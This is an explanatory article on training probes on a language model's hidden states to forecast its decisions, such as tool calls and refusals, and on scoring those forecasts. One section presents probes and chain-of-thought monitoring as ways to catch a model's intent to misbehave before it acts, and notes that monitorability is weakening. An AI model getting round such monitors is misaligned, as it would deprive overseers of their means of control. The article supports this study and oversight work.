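# Predicting a language model's decisions from its hidden states, and how calibrated and stable the predictions are

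## Hidden states, probes and the decisions they forecast

A large language model is a program that responds to a prompt by writing text one small piece at a time. Many responses contain a discrete choice, such as picking option B over option C, refusing a request, or calling an outside tool like a search engine. To produce a response, the model computes many intermediate numbers, which researchers can often use to predict the choice before the model writes anything. They usually use a probe, a small classifier that they train on these numbers while leaving the language model unchanged.

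Suppose a language model has access to a weather tool that takes a place and a time and returns a forecast. A user asks, "Do I need an umbrella in Bergen this afternoon?" The model can call the tool or answer directly, and the task is to predict which it will do.

### From a prompt to the next token

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", as Keller and Eisenmann explain in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). Each token has a numerical identifier, which the model replaces with a list of numbers it learned during training. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's list, and a second step transforms each list separately. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the list for "bat" may start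 with features of both animals and sports, then lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier in the text.

A hidden state is the list of numbers that a model computes for one token at one layer. In the model studied in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), each hidden state contains 2,560 numbers. Qwen3-32B, an open model often used in this research, has 64 layers, so a prompt of 100 tokens produces 6,400 hidden states before the response begins.

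A final step converts the top-layer state of the last token into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs again. If it always picks the most probable token, the same prompt produces the same response. If it samples tokens by their probabilities, the umbrella question might lead to a tool call in eight runs out of ten and a direct answer in the other two. The model's propensity to call is the share of runs that lead to a tool call, here 0.8.

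Many recent models also write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. On the umbrella question, a model might write several hundred words about whether "this afternoon" needs live data before making the tool call.

### What the end of the prompt can reveal

A natural place to read the hidden state is the last token of the prompt, called the pre-generation position because the model has not yet written anything. By then, attention can have gathered information from the whole request, including the town, the time of day and the developer's description of the weather tool.

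A decision is sometimes almost trivial to predict from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. A tool call starts with a special marker token, and when the call opens the response, the top-layer state at that position determines the marker's probability. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, compute the probability of a call this way, by comparing the marker with the most likely alternative token. A chain of thought makes the prediction harder because it puts hundreds of tokens between the hidden state and the decision.

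Training can lead a model to encode information about distant text in its hidden states, because later tokens can attend to whatever the model computes at the end of the prompt. Features that help predict the next token may also happen to help with the ones after it. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes on prompt states from eight models of seven or eight billion parameters. The probes did better than chance at predicting the length of the coming response, the number of steps in a solution, the animal that would appear in a story, and the option the model would pick after first explaining itself.

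It is in one sense unsurprising that hidden states can predict a model's decisions. If a model always takes the most probable token, the prompt alone determines its choice, and the layers add no information about it. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, state the principle formally: if *Z* depends on *X* only through *Y*, then *Z* carries no more information about *X* than *Y* does. But the layers do change the form of the information. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a photograph of a lion with a printout of the image file's raw bytes. The bytes contain at least as much information, but a person could recognize the lion only from the photograph. A successful probe likewise shows that information about the outcome is in a form that a simple classifier can use.

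A hidden state may encode only the topic of the request, rather than a plan, and the topic can be enough to predict the decision. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), a separate text encoder given only the request identified the right tool about as well as the hidden state did.

Probes can also predict only so far ahead, and on some tasks not far at all. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave models strings of digits and asked whether a certain digit occurred an even or an odd number of times. A model solves this by counting in its chain of thought. The probe's accuracy in predicting the final answer stayed around 50%, no better than guessing, until the last digit had entered the count, and then jumped above 90%. On simpler questions, the early states did contain a rough gist of the answer. The umbrella question is probably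 one of these easier cases, since the wording of the request hints so strongly at the answer.

### The probe

The commonest probe is a logistic regression. Write **h** for the hidden state. The probe has one weight for each number in **h**, collected in a list **w**, plus a single constant *b*, and it computes

p(call) = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds everything up, and maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. To set the weights, researchers run the model on many requests, note which ones led to a call, and fit **w** and *b* to those labels. If the sum for the umbrella question is 1.2, the probe puts the probability of a call at about 0.77. If the probe is well calibrated, about 77 of every 100 requests with that probability will end in a call. A probe can rank requests very well and still be poorly calibrated.

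**w** is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far a state lies along it. Some researchers find the direction without fitting, by subtracting the average state of one class from the average state of the other. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) uses this method, which gives a score but not a probability.

Probes come from computer vision. In 2016 Alain and Bengio attached linear classifiers to the intermediate layers of image-recognition networks, named them probes, and compared them to thermometers that measure temperature in many places at once without affecting the network. In ResNet-50, a network for classifying photographs, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block of layers. In 2022 and 2023 Burns and colleagues, Azaria and Mitchell, and Marks and Tegmark looked in language models'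 hidden states for signs of whether a statement is true. According to Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, this work dealt mostly with complete statements, so the text to be judged already existed. Probes were also used to predict future text. In 2023 Pal and colleagues recovered several upcoming tokens from a single hidden state, according to *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), and researchers have since used probes to predict tool calls.

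### What the model will do, whether it will be right, and whether it needs help

Alain and Bengio use a probe to test whether some part of a network contains information about a factor, but they don't specify the factor. Papers on language models use probes to look for three different factors, and often don't distinguish between them.

A *decision* is what the model does, such as whether it calls the weather tool, and is visible in the output. *Correctness* is whether the answer is right, and checking it requires an answer key. For the umbrella question, the key is the actual weather in Bergen. *Need* is whether the model requires the tool to answer reliably. It depends on both the model and the request, and does not change from run to run.

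| What happens on one run of the umbrella question | Decision: does it call? | Correctness: is the answer right? | Need: does it require the tool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model calls the tool and reports the forecast, which proves accurate | yes | yes | yes |
| The model calls the tool but asks for tomorrow's weather, and the answer is wrong | yes | no | yes |
| The model says "yes, take one" without a call, and it rains | no | yes | yes |
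| The model says "yes, take one" without a call, and the sky stays clear | no | no | yes |

In the third row, the model answered correctly even though it did not call the tool it needed. Bergen is so rainy that a model with no live data will often be right to recommend an umbrella. If the request were "Is Bergen usually wet in October?", a model that had learned this fact in training would not need the tool, though it may still call it.

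Researchers also define the need for a tool differently. Cheng and colleagues let a model try each question ten times without the tool and count the tool as needed if the model fails even once. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, force an answer without tools and label the task by whether that answer is correct. If a model can only guess whether it will rain, it would probably be wrong at least once in ten attempts, so the first method would count the tool as needed, while the second could count it as unnecessary after one lucky guess.

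Cheng and colleagues compared whether four small models needed a tool with whether they called it, using 4,000 arithmetic problems with a calculator and 817 factual questions with a search engine. Need and behaviour disagreed on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and on 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions. The models also erred in different directions. Qwen3-8B made 1,526 needless calls to the calculator and missed only 140 that it needed, while Llama-3.2-3B missed 1,559. Llama-3.2-3B had the 54.0% disagreement, so a probe that predicted all of its calculator calls perfectly would be right about need on only 46.0% of the problems, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

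Cheng and colleagues also trained one probe for need and another for the decision. The two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular in the late layers at the last prompt token, where the model computes its prediction of the next token.

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, also distinguish between needing a tool and gaining from it. They score each answer with the tool forced on and with it switched off, and call the difference in score the tool's utility. One of their tasks asks models to describe 500 people and things from real chat logs. Without a web search, the open model GPT-OSS-120B gave poor or middling descriptions of 350 of them, and searching improved 44% of those. For the 150 that the model already described well, searching made 32% of the answers worse, so a needless search can lower the quality of an answer as well as cost money.

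For this reason, the labels in published work need checking. Dong and colleagues list "answer confidence" among a response's behavioural attributes, but the label records whether the answer matched the key, which makes it a correctness target. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), the probe reads the last token of a tool call that the model has already written and estimates whether the call is faulty. This target is also correctness, though of the call rather than the final answer, and the probe would catch the request for tomorrow's weather in the table's second row. It does not predict whether the model will make a call. Correctness and decisions do overlap, which helps explain why they are confused. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that models tend to reply "I don't know" to the same questions that get a low score from the correctness probe.

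### Why anyone wants such forecasts

The most obvious reason to predict a model's decisions is to avoid unnecessary tool calls and reasoning. Sun and colleagues found that the small model Qwen3-1.7B made 864 tool calls on 750 tasks, most of which were easy enough to solve without tools. They then trained a probe to predict whether a tool was needed, and used it to start the model's response with a short sentence saying either that it could solve the task directly or that it needed a tool. Across their models, this cut tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7%. Xu and colleagues applied the same idea to reasoning, using early signals of this kind to let Qwen3-32B skip its chain of thought on up to 16.2% of problems, with a drop of 0.03 in overall accuracy.

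Larger models could also benefit from better decisions about when to search. When Wu and colleagues let GPT-5.5 decide when to search on the description task, it scored 0.85, the same as with no search. Searching only where it helped would have raised the score to 0.94. That figure relies on hindsight, so no forecaster will reach it, but the 0.09 gap leaves room for improvement.

Probes can also give early warning, because a reading at the end of the prompt is available before the first word of the response. The computation adds little delay; Sun and colleagues report an overhead of less than a millisecond for their method. The warning is more useful for a tool that deletes files or sends money than for a weather lookup, because it leaves time to stop the run or ask a person before the model uses the tool.

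The third use concerns the chain of thought. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers monitor this text for signs of intent to misbehave, and warn that the opportunity to do so may be fragile. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Such monitoring works best if the written reasoning is related to how the model reached its choice.

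Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, ask whether reasoning models decide before or after they think. They trained a probe to predict, from the hidden state just before the first word of reasoning, whether the model would call a tool. In two models and on two benchmarks, the probe ranked a random case with a call above a random case without one more than 90% of the time. They read this as evidence that the model encodes its choice before it deliberates in text, but the forecast alone doesn't establish that. If a user asks about this afternoon's weather and the model has a weather tool, almost any sensible line of reasoning ends in a call, so a probe could predict the call even if the model made its decision entirely through the reasoning.

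## Building the predictor step by step

Once researchers have several hundred labelled requests like the umbrella question, fitting a probe takes seconds. The labels and the test need more care, because a mistake in either can make a probe that predicts nothing score well.

### Turning a response into a label

Labelling means recording the model's decision on each prompt. Tool calls are easy to label, since a program can look for the marker that opens a call. For other decisions, researchers often ask the model to answer in a fixed format. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, gave five small models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible, and told them to finish with "(A)" or "(B)". They shuffled which letter meant "yes" and converted the letters back to "yes" or "no" afterwards, so that the labels would reflect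 the models' answers and not a habit of picking A.

Refusals have no fixed format, so a language model usually does the labelling. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B and had the same model label its answers as correct, wrong or refusal. Gemini 3.1 Pro, using web search, agreed with 682 of the labels. In 38 of the other 102 cases, Qwen's label was "refusal" and Gemini's was "wrong". Refusals and wrong answers can be hard to tell apart. One reply that Qwen labelled a refusal, "As of January 2025, there is no Secretary of the Treasury", is also a false statement.

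A faulty parser can cause more errors than a faulty judge. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* tested Qwen 3 4B on 500 requests from BFCL, a public benchmark of tool calls, with a limit of 200 tokens per response. In 352 cases, the model hit the limit in the middle of its chain of thought. The parser then searched the unfinished reasoning for tool names and recorded one of them as the model's call. All 61 of the model's apparent errors came from these responses. After the researchers raised the limit to 1,024 tokens and fixed the parser, three errors remained.

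Even a perfectly parsed label is a random draw if the model samples its tokens. With a propensity of 0.8, the umbrella question gets the label "no call" in one run out of five. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how often refusals vary between runs by sending 876 harmful requests to four models 20 times each, with different random seeds and temperatures (the setting that controls how random the sampling is). Each response was labeled as refusal, partial help or full compliance, and 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, got more than one label. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the majority label 92.5% of the time. Even at temperature zero, where the model should always take the most probable token, 5% to 12% of requests changed label between runs. Larsen attributes this to small differences in the hardware's arithmetic and to inconsistent labeling by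 the judge.

Repeated runs give an estimate of the propensity. If *y*ₖ is 1 when run *k* ends in a call and 0 when it does not, the estimate from *K* runs is

p̂ = (*y*₁ + *y*₂ + … + *y*_K) / *K*.

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) use this formula for a correctness target, the share of runs in which a model solves a problem. They ran smaller models 50 times per problem but the larger GPT-OSS-20B only five times, to save money. The typical error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/*K*). For the umbrella question, that is about 0.18 with five runs and 0.06 with 50. Five runs are enough to identify the more common decision 94% of the time, but not to reliably distinguish a propensity of 0.8 from one of 0.6.

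With a reasoning model, researchers can also test whether the randomness in a decision comes from the chain of thought or the final response. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) generated five chains of thought per prompt and five final responses from each chain. If the responses agree within a chain but differ between chains, the decision depends on which chain of thought the model happened to write.

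A probe can still learn from one run per prompt. Logistic regression fits probabilities, and random differences between runs average out over many similar prompts. For the same total number of runs, 1,000 different prompts run once will usually train a better probe than 200 prompts run five times. Repeated runs matter more in testing. A probe that sees only the prompt must give every run of that prompt the same probability, as *Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) points out for its four answers per prompt. This limits the score any such probe can reach.

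### Choosing a token and a layer

The researcher next chooses which token's hidden state to read, and from which layer. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) describes the usual ways to choose a token. Some researchers use a fixed position, such as the end of the prompt. Others use a token tied to the subject, such as the last token of a name, or combine many tokens, for example by averaging the probe's scores over a whole response.

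A forecast can use only the prompt. The prompt's last token is the natural place to read the hidden state because it can draw on the whole request and comes just before the response. Kazei also points out that reading at a later token would mix what the model had computed from the question with what it had already written.

"The last token" is ambiguous because chat software adds markers after the user's text to end the user's turn and open the assistant's. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) predicted models' preferences between tasks from three positions among these markers, with very similar results. In Gemma-3-27B, averaging the hidden states over the words of the task worked visibly worse.

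Decisions are easier to predict from hidden states read during the chain of thought, but this changes what an accurate prediction shows. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies a model that can abstain from acting, and scores its probes by ROC-AUC, the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. Through the first three quarters of the reasoning, the probes scored 0.64 to 0.68, hardly better than the 0.63 of a classifier that saw only the text. At the end of the reasoning, they scored 0.976. The model may have written down its decision by then, so the probe could just be picking up the text.

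To choose a layer, researchers usually train a separate probe at each one and compare their performance. Esakkiraja and colleagues trained probes at about every fourth layer and at nine positions, from the end of the prompt to the first token after the reasoning. The best layer depends on the target. In Kazei's experiments with Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers, the probe that separated refusals from wrong answers did best at the last layer, with 89.4% accuracy, while the correctness probe peaked at layer 18. With few examples, a peak can also be due to chance. On a subset of 153 obscure questions, the correctness probe peaked at layer 7, but its scores at nearly every other layer differed from that peak by no more than the normal variation between test folds.

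The last layer's hidden states aren't directly comparable with those of other layers in one widely used library, which applies an extra rescaling step only to the last layer. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) found that the average length of the hidden states fell from 393 at layer 27 to 273 at layer 28 because of this rescaling, so the same fixed probe can behave differently at layer 28.

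### Fitting the classifier

The classifier's input is now a table with one row per request, containing the hidden state **h** and the label *y*. Logistic regression, introduced above, computes p = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*). Fitting means choosing the weights **w** and the constant *b* that minimise

−(1/*N*) Σ [*y* log p + (1 − *y*) log(1 − p)] + λ‖**w**‖²,

where the sum runs over the *N* training requests. The bracket penalises confident mistakes. If the probe gives the umbrella question a probability of 0.77 and the model makes the call, the cost is 0.26; if the model answers directly, it is 1.47. The last term, with a strength λ that the researcher sets, penalises large weights and is called regularisation.

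Without regularisation, the probe can easily overfit. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* uses 444 programming tasks and hidden states of 2,560 numbers each. When each hidden state has more numbers than there are training examples, a linear classifier can almost always separate those examples perfectly, even if their labels are random. It may then do no better than guessing on new requests. Regularisation discourages these accidental fits by penalising large weights.

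Another remedy is to give the classifier fewer numbers. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the hidden states vary most and describes each state by its position along them. Kazei used PCA to reduce 2,048 numbers to 16. The code study kept enough directions to preserve 95% of the variation and added a penalty, and the setting it selected most often had the strongest penalty available. PCA doesn't use the labels, so it could discard a direction that matters for the decision but varies little. That didn't happen in Kazei's data, where two directions separated refusals from wrong answers with 86.9% accuracy, compared with 73.2% for always guessing "wrong".

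The difference between class means, which needs no fitting, is

**w** = **μ**(call) − **μ**(no call).

A new request's score is **w** · **h**. Cox and colleagues instead use the cosine of the angle between **w** and **h**, so that the magnitude of **h** doesn't affect the score. The method is hard to overfit, but it ignores variation within each class. Suppose one number in the hidden state is slightly higher on average before a call but also varies widely with the length of the prompt. Using the class means gives that number its full weight, while logistic regression can reduce the weight. The two methods may therefore find very different directions in the same data, as in Kazei's work, where the directions were 63° apart.

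A two-layer network can draw a curved boundary between the classes:

p = σ(**v** · ReLU(**Uh** + **c**) + *b*).

The matrix **U** turns the hidden state into a shorter list of new numbers, ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, and the weights **v** combine the rest. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained networks of this kind to predict whether the intermediate answers in a chain of thought were correct. They used a weighted loss because most of the answers were correct. They tried many sizes and kept the smallest of the ten best performers, which was often a linear probe, a network with no middle layer.

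A network's extra flexibility can help or hurt. Lugoloobi and colleagues predicted whether GPT-OSS-20B's majority answer over five runs would be correct on mathematics problems, with the model at its highest reasoning setting. The network reached a ROC-AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.64 for the linear probe. When they predicted the model's success rate on another set of problems, the network's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.11 with the true rate, compared with 0.40 for the linear probe's. It is therefore sensible to start with a linear probe and switch to a network only if it predicts better on new data.

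### Choosing among many tools

A yes-or-no probe can't represent an agent's choice among 15 tools. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* extends the class-mean method to many options. For each tool, the researchers take two or three example requests and average their hidden states at the last prompt token to get a tool vector. They then predict that the model will call the tool whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to a new request's hidden state. In the main experiments, the prompt already contains the opening of the tool call, so the model's next word is the tool's name.

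On an artificial list of 15 very different tools, a version of this method that first subtracts the average state found the right tool for 94% to 98% of requests in three models. On BFCL, it found the right tool for only 53% to 74% of requests, while the models themselves wrote the correct tool name for 90% to 95%. A prediction counts as right if it matches the benchmark's label, so the method's scores measure how well the vectors identify the appropriate tool, which may not be the tool the model calls.

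To test whether the vectors follow the model's choice, the researchers showed each request twice with the same ten tools in a different order. They looked at the cases where the model changed its answer, since the wording of the request cannot explain the change. For Gemma 3 4B, the prediction matched the answer given under the same order 172 times and the answer from the other order 75 times. The corresponding counts were 76 and 76 for Qwen 3 4B, and 92 and 80 for Llama 3.1 8B. Only Gemma's result gives good evidence that vectors taken at the end of the prompt capture the model's choice.

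Tool vectors can also change the call, through an intervention called steering. To move the model from tool *a* to tool *b*, the researchers add a multiple of the difference between the two vectors to the hidden state:

**h** ← **h** + α(**t**_b − **t**_a).

They steered once, at the last prompt token, with α = 0.7. Eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters each then wrote the target tool's full name for 56% to 78% of the 210 ordered pairs of tools. Without steering, the models named the target in at most 1% of pairs, and random vectors of the same length switched at most three pairs. With real tools and newly worded requests, steering's success rate fell to between 31% and 53%.

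Much of this effect comes from changing the first token that the model writes, which is all an edit at the last layer can change. Four of the 15 tools have names beginning with "get", and the edit could not switch a request from one of these to another. At the last layer, directly raising the score of the target's first token worked at least as well. In the middle layers of the three models that the researchers examined closely, however, the tool-vector direction switched more calls than a direction built only to raise the name's score, so there it seems to affect which tool the model chooses as well as which token it writes.

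A call may be more likely to go wrong if the request is almost equally similar to two tool vectors. In one example with five tools, the method misclassified only one of 30 requests, mistaking a scheduling request for a note. That request also had the smallest gap between its two highest similarities. On BFCL, ranking calls by this gap separated wrong calls from right ones with a ROC-AUC of 0.74 to 0.79 in three models.

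That result is weaker than it looks. Each model made only 10 to 19 errors, and nearly all of them involved tool lists where at least two tools had example requests. Checking a list for this property requires no language model, yet it ranked the errors almost as well as the gap did, at 0.72 to 0.75. Within those lists, the gap scored only 0.51 to 0.63. The vectors also did not help to correct the calls. Accuracy fell in every model when the researchers switched the calls with the smallest gaps to the tool that the vectors predicted.

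### Splitting the data

A probe's score is informative only if it comes from requests not used to build the probe. Researchers usually set aside a test set or use cross-validation, where they divide the data into parts and test on each part in turn after training on the others. Information can still leak from the test data into the probe.

Near-copies of training questions in the test data are one thing that can make a probe's score too high. If "Do I need an umbrella in Bergen?" is in the training data and "Should I take an umbrella in Bergen?" is in the test data, the probe can get the second right by remembering the first.

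The leak can also lower a score. Yen trained a probe to detect whether a passage in the prompt contradicted the model's knowledge, using pairs of near-identical prompts with opposite labels. When a random split separated the pairs, the probe matched test prompts to their twins in the training set and gave them the twins' labels, which were wrong, so its accuracy was 24.4%. Keeping both prompts of a pair on the same side of the split raised accuracy to 56%.

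Repeated runs of a prompt share exactly the same hidden state at the end of the prompt, so all five runs of the umbrella question must go on the same side of the train-test split. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) groups its data by task for this reason. Short, formulaic responses can also produce duplicate states, even when the prompts differ. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) found such duplicates and grouped them too.

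Choosing the best layer on the test data causes a different leak. Suppose the hidden states contain no information about the decision, so every layer's probe is guessing, and half the requests lead to a call. On 100 test requests, a probe's accuracy will typically be about five percentage points above or below 50%. A researcher who tests many layers and reports the best will pick one that scored well by luck. If the layers' results are independent, the average best score is roughly as follows.

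| Layers tried | Best accuracy on 100 test requests | Best accuracy on 1,000 test requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 56% | 52% |
| 10 | 58% | 52% |
| 30 | 60% | 53% |

On fresh requests, the winning probe would fall to 50%. Neighbouring layers in a real model are similar, so the inflation is usually smaller than in the table. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), which draws on 2,047 ordinary machine-learning datasets, reports that choosing models or settings on test data raises ROC-AUC by 0.013 to 0.045.

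Choosing the layer with the best test score can inflate a result slightly, which matters more when the result is weak. Cox and colleagues report the best-scoring layer for each model and task. This can hardly matter where the probe scores 0.99, but their results on logical deduction, which start at 0.69, may be a little too high. Kazei, who takes the best of 29 layers, warns that this selection alone could produce an advantage of a couple of percentage points over a text-only classifier.

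The solution is to choose the layer without the test data. In the code study, the researchers held out a fifth of the tasks, used cross-validation on the rest to choose the layer and the penalty, and then tested the chosen probe on the held-out tasks. They repeated this 50 times with different splits and got an average ROC-AUC of 0.881. The procedure chose layer 30 in 16 of the splits and layer 29 in 13. The eight candidate layers performed almost identically, so choosing the layer on the test data would have inflated the score very little here.

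Test data can leak in the same way into the threshold, the score above which the system predicts a call. Suppose five of ten test requests led to a call, and the outcomes, ordered from the probe's highest score to its lowest, are: direct, call, call, call, direct, direct, direct, call, direct, call. A call outranks a direct answer in 13 of the 25 possible pairs, so the ranking is barely better than chance. Yet a threshold just below the fourth score gets seven of the ten right, and a researcher who chose it after seeing the outcomes could report 70% accuracy. This leak doesn't affect ROC-AUC, which uses no threshold, but it can affect accuracy and false-alarm counts. Esakkiraja and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the threshold at 0.5. If a system needs a different one, perhaps because a missed call does more harm than a false alarm, the researcher can choose it on a separate validation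 set before looking at the test data.

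## Scoring the forecasts: ROC-AUC, calibration error and Brier score

Researchers usually score a probe's forecasts with ROC-AUC, expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score. Which of two probes scores better can depend on the measure, and a test set of eight requests to the assistant with the weather tool shows why. An outcome of 1 means the model called the tool, and 0 means it answered directly.

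| Request | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability of a call | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Outcome | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The probe made two clear mistakes. It predicted a call on request C, which the model answered directly, and a direct answer on request F, where the model made a call.

### Computing the three measures

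ROC-AUC measures ranking. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes it as the share of bets you would win by always backing the positive case in a random pair, which here is the request that led to a call:

ROC-AUC = (1 / (*n*₁*n*₀)) Σ S(*p*ᵢ, *p*ⱼ).

Here *n*₁ is the number of requests with a call and *n*₀ the number without. The sum runs over every pair of a request *i* with a call and a request *j* without one, and S is 1 if *p*ᵢ is higher than *p*ⱼ, ½ if they are equal and 0 if *p*ᵢ is lower. Requests A and B have higher probabilities than all four requests answered directly, D is higher than three of them, and F is higher than two. That makes 13 of the 16 pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 13/16 = 0.8125.

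ROC-AUC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of calls caught against the share of direct answers flagged by mistake. As a researcher lowers the threshold from 1 to 0, the probe flags more requests, so it catches more of the calls but also raises more false alarms. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve*, explain that this area equals the chance of correctly ranking a random pair of one call and one direct answer, whatever the distribution of the scores.

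The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome:

Brier = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)².

For the eight requests, the squared differences add up to 1.40, and averaging them gives a score of 0.175. Lower scores are better. C and F contribute 0.49 each, together 70% of the total. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed the score for rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. Brier added the squared differences for "rain" and "no rain", so his version runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the modern figure.

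ECE measures calibration. In the usual version, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) describes, the researcher divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins of equal width and sorts the forecasts into them. For each bin *k*, which holds *n*ₖ forecasts, she compares the average forecast p̄ₖ with the observed frequency ȳₖ:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) |p̄ₖ − ȳₖ|.

With two bins, the upper one holds A to D. Their average forecast is 0.75 and three of the four led to a call, so the gap is 0. The lower bin has an average forecast of 0.25 and one call in four requests, so its gap is also 0, and the ECE is 0. With four bins of two requests each, every bin has a gap of 0.15, so the ECE is 0.15. A and B, for example, have an average forecast of 0.85, and both led to a call. With eight bins, each request has its own bin and the ECE is 0.35. The forecasts and outcomes are the same in all three cases,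 so an ECE means little without the number of bins.

Much of the literature on calibration applies ECE to the model's confidence that its answer is correct, rather than to the probability of a call.

### A good ranking with bad probabilities

Suppose a second probe halves each of the first probe's probabilities, so A gets 0.45 and H gets 0.05. A third probe ignores the hidden state and always gives 0.5.

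| Forecasts | ROC-AUC | Brier score | ECE, two bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8125 | 0.175 | 0 |
| Halved | 0.8125 | 0.256 | 0.25 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

Halving the forecasts leaves their order unchanged, so the ROC-AUC stays the same. But the probabilities are now far too low, averaging 0.25 when half of the requests led to a call. A system that predicts a call only when the probability exceeds 0.5 would never predict one.

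The constant forecast has a better Brier score and ECE than the halved forecasts, although it doesn't distinguish between requests. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) gives the same example with pictures of cats and dogs, where a classifier that always outputs 0.5 on an even mixture is perfectly calibrated but of little use. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) and *CALIBER* (2026) report ROC-AUC alongside ECE because of cases like this.

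ROC-AUC is the right measure of whether a hidden state contains information about a decision. The halved probe is as good as the original for this purpose, since anyone who sees that its forecasts are half as large as they should be can double them. Rescaling can't improve the constant forecast's ranking, because requests that all have the same score will still have equal scores afterward.

A high ROC-AUC can be misleading about how a probe will perform in use, because it doesn't depend on the base rate. Suppose that at some threshold a probe flags 80% of the requests that lead to a tool call and 10% of those answered directly. If half of all requests lead to a call, 89% of the flags are correct. If the tool deletes files and only 5% of requests lead to a call, 30% of the flags are correct. The ROC curve is the same in both cases. Hanley and McNeil warn that the area under the curve measures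 how well a test distinguishes sick patients from healthy ones, but doesn't account for how common the disease is or how serious each kind of error is.

### What goes into a Brier score

Suppose the true chance of a call is *q* and the probe states *p*. The expected squared difference is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

Only the first term on the right depends on the forecast, and it is smallest when *p* = *q*. A forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by stating the probability it has grounds for. Brier wanted this property because weather forecasters of his day could often improve their scores by forecasting something other than what they expected. He wrote that a forecaster "is fooling nobody but himself" if he puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

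The second term, *q*(1 − *q*), comes from randomness that no forecast can remove. For the umbrella question, where the propensity is 0.8, this term is 0.16.

Over a whole test set, the score splits into three parts. The meteorologist Allan Murphy published this split in 1973, and Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation. Group the requests by the forecast they received, and write *P*ₖ for the forecast in group *k*, ȳₖ for the frequency of calls in that group and ȳ for the base rate. Then

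Brier = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*P*ₖ − ȳₖ)² − Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(ȳₖ − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ).

The first sum is the calibration part, which Murphy called reliability, and it is 0 if the forecasts match the frequencies. The second sum is the resolution, which lowers the score. It is large if the probe sorts the requests into groups with very different frequencies. The last term is the uncertainty, which depends only on the base rate.

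A forecaster that always states the base rate has a calibration part of 0 and a resolution of 0, so its Brier score is ȳ(1 − ȳ). A probe has to score lower than this to improve on the base rate. The threshold is 0.25 if half of the requests lead to a call, 0.09 if a tenth do and about 0.02 if one in fifty does. A Brier score of 0.10 would be much better than the base-rate forecast's in the first case, but worse in the other two. Researchers therefore often report the proportional improvement, 1 − Brier/(ȳ(1 − ȳ)). For the eight requests, this is 0.30 for the original forecasts and −0.025 for the halved ones.

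A forecaster doesn't know the test set's base rate in advance and has to estimate it from earlier data, but an error in the estimate usually worsens the Brier score only slightly. In Brier's own example, it rained on three occasions out of ten, so a constant forecast of 0.3 scores 0.21 on the modern scale and a constant forecast of 0.2 scores 0.22. The actual forecasts scored 0.095.

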